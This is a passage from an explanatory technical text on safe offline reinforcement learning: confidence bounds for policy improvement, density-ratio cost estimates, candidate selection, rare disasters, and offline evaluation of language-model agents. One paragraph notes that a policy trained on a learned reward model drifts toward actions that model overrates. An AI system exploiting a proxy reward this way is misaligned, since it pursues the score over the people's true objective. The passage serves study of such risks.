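A limited trial can also stay close to the old policy. If the owner follows the riskier candidate in 10% of Normal steps and the incumbent in the rest, the machine runs fast 14% of the time. No density ratio then exceeds 1.4, and the trial collects more of the fast steps that are scarce in the log. The trial's value is 0.652, about 0.1 below the incumbent's, whereas full deployment would lose 0.865 per step.

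### High-confidence policy improvement

The procedure comes from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The algorithm takes a log, a minimum acceptable value and an error rate δ, and returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found". The chance that it returns a policy whose value is below the minimum should be at most δ.

One method is to search for a candidate policy on a fifth of the recorded runs and keep the rest for a single test of that candidate. Testing more policies on the same data increases the risk of returning a bad one. If each test can wrongly pass a bad policy with probability δ, then testing two policies and returning either one that passes can return a bad policy with probability as high as 2δ. The risk would be much worse in a search over thousands of policies.

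The test weights whole trajectories and computes the lower bound with a concentration inequality, a t-test or a bootstrap. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm "semi-safe" when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap, because the error rate may then exceed δ.

The first test of the bounds used simulated numbers with a heavy upper tail, like that of weighted returns. In 100,000 trials, the 95% bound from the concentration inequality was never wrong. The bootstrap bound was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended, and the t-test bound was wrong less often than that on small samples.

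Because the inequality is conservative, the version that uses it needs more data. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, it never changed the policy when it had 50 runs. It found an improvement with 900, and all three versions reached an optimal policy with 5,000. When Thomas and colleagues repeated the procedure as new runs came in, the bootstrap version could certify improvements after as few as 50 runs. The procedure wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, and never on a small grid or on a marketing task based on a company's real data.

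However, repetition adds risk. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrects this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. At δ = 5%, the risk over ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

Trajectory weights make the method impractical for long records. A density ratio is a natural replacement, but it gives up two protections. First, the concentration inequality holds for any number of runs when the action probabilities are known, whereas an estimated ratio can be biased by an unknown amount. Second, Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so when the log lacks some of the new policy's actions, the missing runs can only lower the trajectory-weighted estimate. A ratio that the analyst forces to average 1 lacks this protection, so the procedure checks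 coverage separately.

### One ratio for every cost

The density ratio is particularly useful for safety because it does not depend on the reward. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the same weights work for any bounded function of the state and action. A hospital could use one set of weights to estimate hours of low blood pressure, the total dose of norepinephrine and the number of arrhythmias. It could also use them for a harm it identified only after estimating the ratio.

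The function can also be nonlinear in the reward. In *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) point out that a Q-function for the reward cannot be converted into a Q-function for, say, the number of steps with a reward below −5. Each such quantity needs its own Q-function, but the same density ratio can weight the data for all of them.

Adding more cost tests does not make a harmful policy more likely to pass. A policy must pass every test to be adopted, so one that exceeds the limit on arrhythmias must pass the arrhythmia test, and with a valid 95% bound this happens at most 5% of the time. More tests do make the procedure more likely to reject a harmless policy.

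The weights can still give less accurate estimates for some costs than for others, so the analyst needs test functions suited to each cost, especially when most of the harm occurs in rare states.

### Why semi-gradient DICE gets costs wrong

Some algorithms use a density ratio to learn a policy and estimate its costs at the same time. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that a popular way to stabilise their training ruins the cost estimates.

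The starting point is OptiDICE, which looks for the occupancy with the highest reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the log. The occupancy must satisfy the balance equation, and a function ν(s) enforces this in each state. The algorithm minimises

(1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀)] + α · E_D[ f\*(e(s,a)/α) ], with e(s,a) = r + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

where α sets the strength of the penalty and f\* is a convex function whose slope is the density ratio w. At the minimum, changing ν in any one state has no first-order effect. For state s, this condition is

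(1 − γ) · p0(s) + γ · (weighted flow into s) − Σₐ d^D(s,a) · w(s,a) = 0

which is the balance equation. The flow term is there because ν(s) also appears as the next-state value in the records that lead to s.

Semi-gradient methods treat the next-state value as a constant when they update ν, as fitted Q-iteration does with its targets. The flow term then disappears. They also replace the start distribution with the distribution of states in the log, so all that remains is

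d^D(s) − Σₐ d^D(s,a) · w(s,a) = 0

Dividing by d^D(s) shows that the weights average 1 over the logged actions within each state, as the action ratio π(a|s)/b(a|s) does. The condition doesn't link one state to another, so the solution contains no information about how often the new policy would reach each state. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing gradient, not to the replaced start distribution.

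An action correction gives the machine's Faults a weight of 1, so the estimated time in Fault for the policy that runs fast half the time is 3.2%, the same as the old policy's rate. The true figure is 14.1%. An algorithm with a 5% limit on time in Fault would detect no violation and could keep learning to run the machine fast.

Semi-gradients make training more stable, and they always leave at least one action with a positive weight in every state. OptiDICE, by contrast, can give zero weight to every action in a state, which leaves no logged action to learn from there. These advantages help explain why researchers adopted semi-gradients for learning policies even though they make evaluation unreliable.

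Kim and colleagues keep the action correction, then hold it fixed while solving the balance equation for the missing state ratio. Multiplying the two gives a full density ratio. The equation already determines the state ratio, but they add a convex objective so that the problem becomes a single minimisation instead of a minimax problem over two functions. Using single samples inside a convex function would cause bias, as in DualDICE, so they first train another network to estimate the average needed there.

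The complete algorithm, CORSDICE, alternates between learning a policy for the reward minus λ times the cost and estimating that policy's cost with the full ratio. It raises λ if the estimate is above the limit and lowers λ if it is below.

In randomly generated problems small enough to check exactly, OptiDICE and the repaired ratio satisfied the balance equation, while the unrepaired semi-gradient ratio did not. Kim and colleagues then estimated the returns of learned policies for three simulated robots. The root-mean-square errors were:

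| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action correction alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With the repaired state ratio | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| State ratio trained against a test function | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The repair reduced the error by a factor of 3 to 12. These are errors in reward, so they are only indirect evidence for the claim about costs, although the reward and cost estimates use the same weights. DualDICE was also at a small disadvantage because it needs an explicit policy and had to use one extracted from the action correction.

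On a benchmark of 38 simulated tasks, CORSDICE's average cost was within the limit on all 38. The average cost of COptiDICE, an earlier method that uses the full gradient, was within the limit on 12. Imitating the safe logged runs met the limit on 30 tasks, but with lower average rewards than CORSDICE in each of the three groups of tasks. These figures are averages over repeated runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

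### Choosing among many candidates

Suppose an analyst scores 20 candidate policies that all have a true value of 0.75, the same as the incumbent's. The estimates are unbiased and independent, each with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the 20 will be about 0.94 on average, which overstates that policy's value by 0.19. If the analyst tests each candidate against 0.75 with a one-sided 95% bound, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

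The exaggeration is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. If ten of the candidates had a standard error of 0.02 and ten had 0.2, one of the noisy ten would almost always have the highest score, which would average about 1.06. Estimates are usually noisiest for the policies that differ most from the logged behaviour, so choosing the highest score favours the policies with the least evidence.

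Scoring the winner again on fresh records removes the exaggeration, so its estimate averages 0.75. If there are too few records to set some aside, the analyst can test each of the 20 candidates at an error rate of 0.25%, which keeps the overall error rate below 5%. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) instead limits the expected share of bad policies among those that pass. This criterion is less strict and suits a team that plans to run several policies.

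Often the aim is only to choose a few policies for a live trial, and choosing those with the highest lower bounds can then leave out the best one. Suppose the trial has room for two of three candidates. A is known to be worth 0.80 and B 0.78, while C is equally likely to be worth 0.50 or 1.00. C has the lowest mean and the lowest lower bound, so ranking by either would select A and B. That trial would miss the best policy half the time, while a trial of A and C would always include it.

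Yang, Dai and colleagues handle such choices by estimating a whole distribution of plausible values for each policy. Their method, BayesDICE, starts with a prior distribution over density ratios and shifts it towards ratios that violate the balance equation less. A ratio drawn from the resulting distribution gives one plausible value for the policy, and many draws give the distribution of values. The selection procedure then works as follows:

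1. Choose the measure that matters, such as regret@2.
2. Draw a plausible value for every candidate.
3. Score each possible ranking as if these values were true.
4. Repeat with many draws, and keep the ranking with the best average score.

On a two-armed bandit and on Reacher, ranking policies by the metric used to judge the selection worked better than ranking them by the mean or by a bound. Ranking by the lower bound almost always did worse than ranking by either the mean or the upper bound. Using BayesDICE also led to better choices than using DualDICE or high-confidence lower bounds from importance sampling.

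These were small problems, and trying every ranking soon becomes impractical, since ten candidates already have 3.6 million possible rankings. The method also treats the candidates' values as independent, although errors from a shared log will often push their estimates in the same direction. The results concern shortlists, so for full deployment without a trial, the owner of the machine would still want the lower bound.

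When no usable reward is available, an analyst can rank policies by how closely they follow an expert, as Da, Jenkins and colleagues (2023) do in *Probabilistic Offline Policy Ranking with Approximate Bayesian Computation*. They estimate a distribution for the probability that a candidate acts as the expert would, and can compare candidates by the worst 5% of that distribution. The worst 5% represents low agreement with the expert, which need not mean a bad outcome for a patient. A policy that improves on the expert would also score lower for acting differently.

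### Rare disasters

A policy that earns 1 at every step has the same value as one that earns 2 in 999 steps out of 1,000 and loses 998 in the other, but most owners would not consider them equally good. Tracking such large losses separately from the reward solves this problem only if the log contains information about how often they happen.

Suppose 10,000 independent logged steps contain no disasters. The weighted estimate of the new policy's disaster rate is then zero, and the normal confidence interval around it has zero width. But if the old policy's true rate were 3 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no disasters, so 3 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound on that rate. With density ratios of up to 4.4375, as in the machine example, the new policy's rate could be 4.4375 times as high, so its upper bound is about 1.3 disasters per 1,000 steps.

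The log would need about 13 million independent steps without a disaster to bring that bound down to one in a million steps. A better estimator would not help much, because the problem is that too few steps were observed. Evidence about very rare harms usually has to come from other sources, such as engineering tests, simulation or records of near misses.

When the bad outcomes are less rare, an analyst can estimate the whole distribution of returns. In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit a function f(s,a,τ) that gives the return below which a fraction τ of runs would fall. At τ = 0.05, for example, it gives the return that separates the worst 5% of runs from the rest.

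The method resembles fitted Q-evaluation. For each logged transition, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and a next action a′ from the target policy. The target is r + γf(s′,a′,u), which is one randomly drawn return instead of the average return. At quantile level τ = 0.05, the regression penalises a prediction that is too high 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the best prediction has only 5% of the targets below it. The method draws τ at random and learns all the quantiles in one function, whereas earlier methods fitted a fixed list of them.

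Kuang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, estimating the whole distribution requires no larger a sample than estimating the mean by conventional methods. They also report more accurate estimates of the mean. A hospital could use the estimated distribution to reject a rule that raises average survival time but makes the worst courses worse. But the estimate can't reveal a disaster that is missing from the log, because every target comes from recorded rewards and transitions.

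### Rewards that leave something out

A bound on the reward doesn't protect against harms that the reward leaves out. Suppose the machine's reward counted a Fault step as a loss of 1, because it included lost output but not injuries. The policy that runs fast half the time would then have a value of 1.148, against 1.033 for the incumbent. With enough data, it would pass the reward test even though it spends more than four times as long in Fault as the incumbent. A separate limit on Faults would stop it, but only if the people designing the test anticipated the need for one.

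The choice of weights can also reverse a conclusion. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) evaluated rules for when a language-model health coach should use tools such as web search or code. Never using tools ranked first on a score that combined tool success with a small engagement signal, at 0.328 compared with 0.229 for always using them. When the score also included users' ratings, always using tools ranked first at 0.304, and never using them scored 0.044.

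Averages over people can hide harm in the same way. For people with low health literacy and high self-confidence, always using tools did much worse than never using them, on both tool outcomes and satisfaction. The pilot had only seven users in four such groups, so each group's figures describe one or two people and are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

A learned reward adds the risk that the estimate may be accurate for that reward but not for the true objective. Chen and colleagues describe the reward models used to train language models as stand-ins that need new validation for every task and drift from the true objective under optimisation. A policy trained to score well on such a model will tend to favour actions that the model overrates, and the density ratio then gives these actions extra weight.

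### People and systems that react

The environment may change after logging, possibly because of the new policy itself. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas et al.) warns that its guarantees are then only approximate, and mentions that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason.

Suppose one crew repairs all the machines in a factory. Under the old policy, the crew is seldom busy and repairs a Fault with probability 0.5 per step. If every machine switched to running fast half the time, breakdowns would be five times as common per Normal step. The overloaded crew's repair probability might drop to 0.25, which would lower the new policy's value from −0.117 to −0.99. No log from the old policy could show this, because the crew was never overloaded.

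A trial on one machine would not show this effect either, because one extra machine adds little to the crew's work. The owner would have to expand in stages and measure the repair rate at each stage. The same applies when doctors begin to trust a recommendation too much, or when users learn what a recommender rewards.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model browses websites, runs code or talks to a customer over many turns. Its action is a piece of text, and its state is the entire history of the episode, which rarely repeats. The exact density ratio is therefore a product of action ratios, as it is for ENIGMA's conversations.

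*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how unequal such products become by comparing agents with the models that had produced the logs. The tasks included answering questions, shopping online and doing household chores in a text game. Depending on the task, the trajectory weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. When weights vary this much, a single run tends to supply nearly all of the weight in weighted importance sampling.

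Their alternative, ADWM, simulates the environment. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a web page, into a vector. After the agent acts, a diffusion model generates the vector for the next observation, and an adapter turns it into input the agent can read. Another network predicts the reward. Averaging over many simulated episodes gives the estimate without running the agent under test in the real environment.

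ADWM also steers each simulated observation towards futures in which the agent's own actions are more likely. This is questionable in principle, because a real website's response depends on what the agent has done, not on what it will do later. But removing this steering lowered the rank correlation with true performance on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30.

Across six comparisons, the rank correlation averaged 0.82 for ADWM, 0.48 for weighted importance sampling, 0.10 for fitted Q-evaluation and −0.61 for ordinary importance sampling. Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that some of the high correlations for weighted importance sampling came from ties caused by numerical underflow. They did not test a stationary density ratio.

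The agents were also fairly easy to rank. Five of the six comparisons used versions of a single agent that took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and more randomness usually means worse performance. Each correlation is computed from only five points, so the correlations are very uncertain, and one has a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1.00. The results concern only rankings, so ADWM cannot yet provide the lower bound that the decision procedure needs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest using it to choose which agents deserve a small live test.

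Ozolcer and Bae made the problem smaller by leaving the language model unchanged and evaluating only two decisions per turn: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. These decisions have eight possible combinations, which makes the ratios of action probabilities manageable. They had to estimate the logging probabilities from the data, and they capped the ratios at 50.

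Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn as a separate decision and make no claim about long-run value. In their pilot, average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth, so effects that build up over a conversation may well matter. A density ratio could in principle account for them if a short summary of the conversation were an adequate state. That approach would suit a new rule for using tools, but not a new language model, which changes the text of every reply.

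Better logging would help with part of the difficulty. A company that runs its own agent can record the probability of each action, and Chen and colleagues recommend choosing whether to weight by response, turn or longer stretch according to the quantity being estimated. But they list gaps that no choice of weights can fill: actions the logged agent never took, tool states that never arose, and user intentions that the transcript does not record. They consider it an open problem how much an analyst can conclude about a multi-turn agent when the users' behaviour is unknown.
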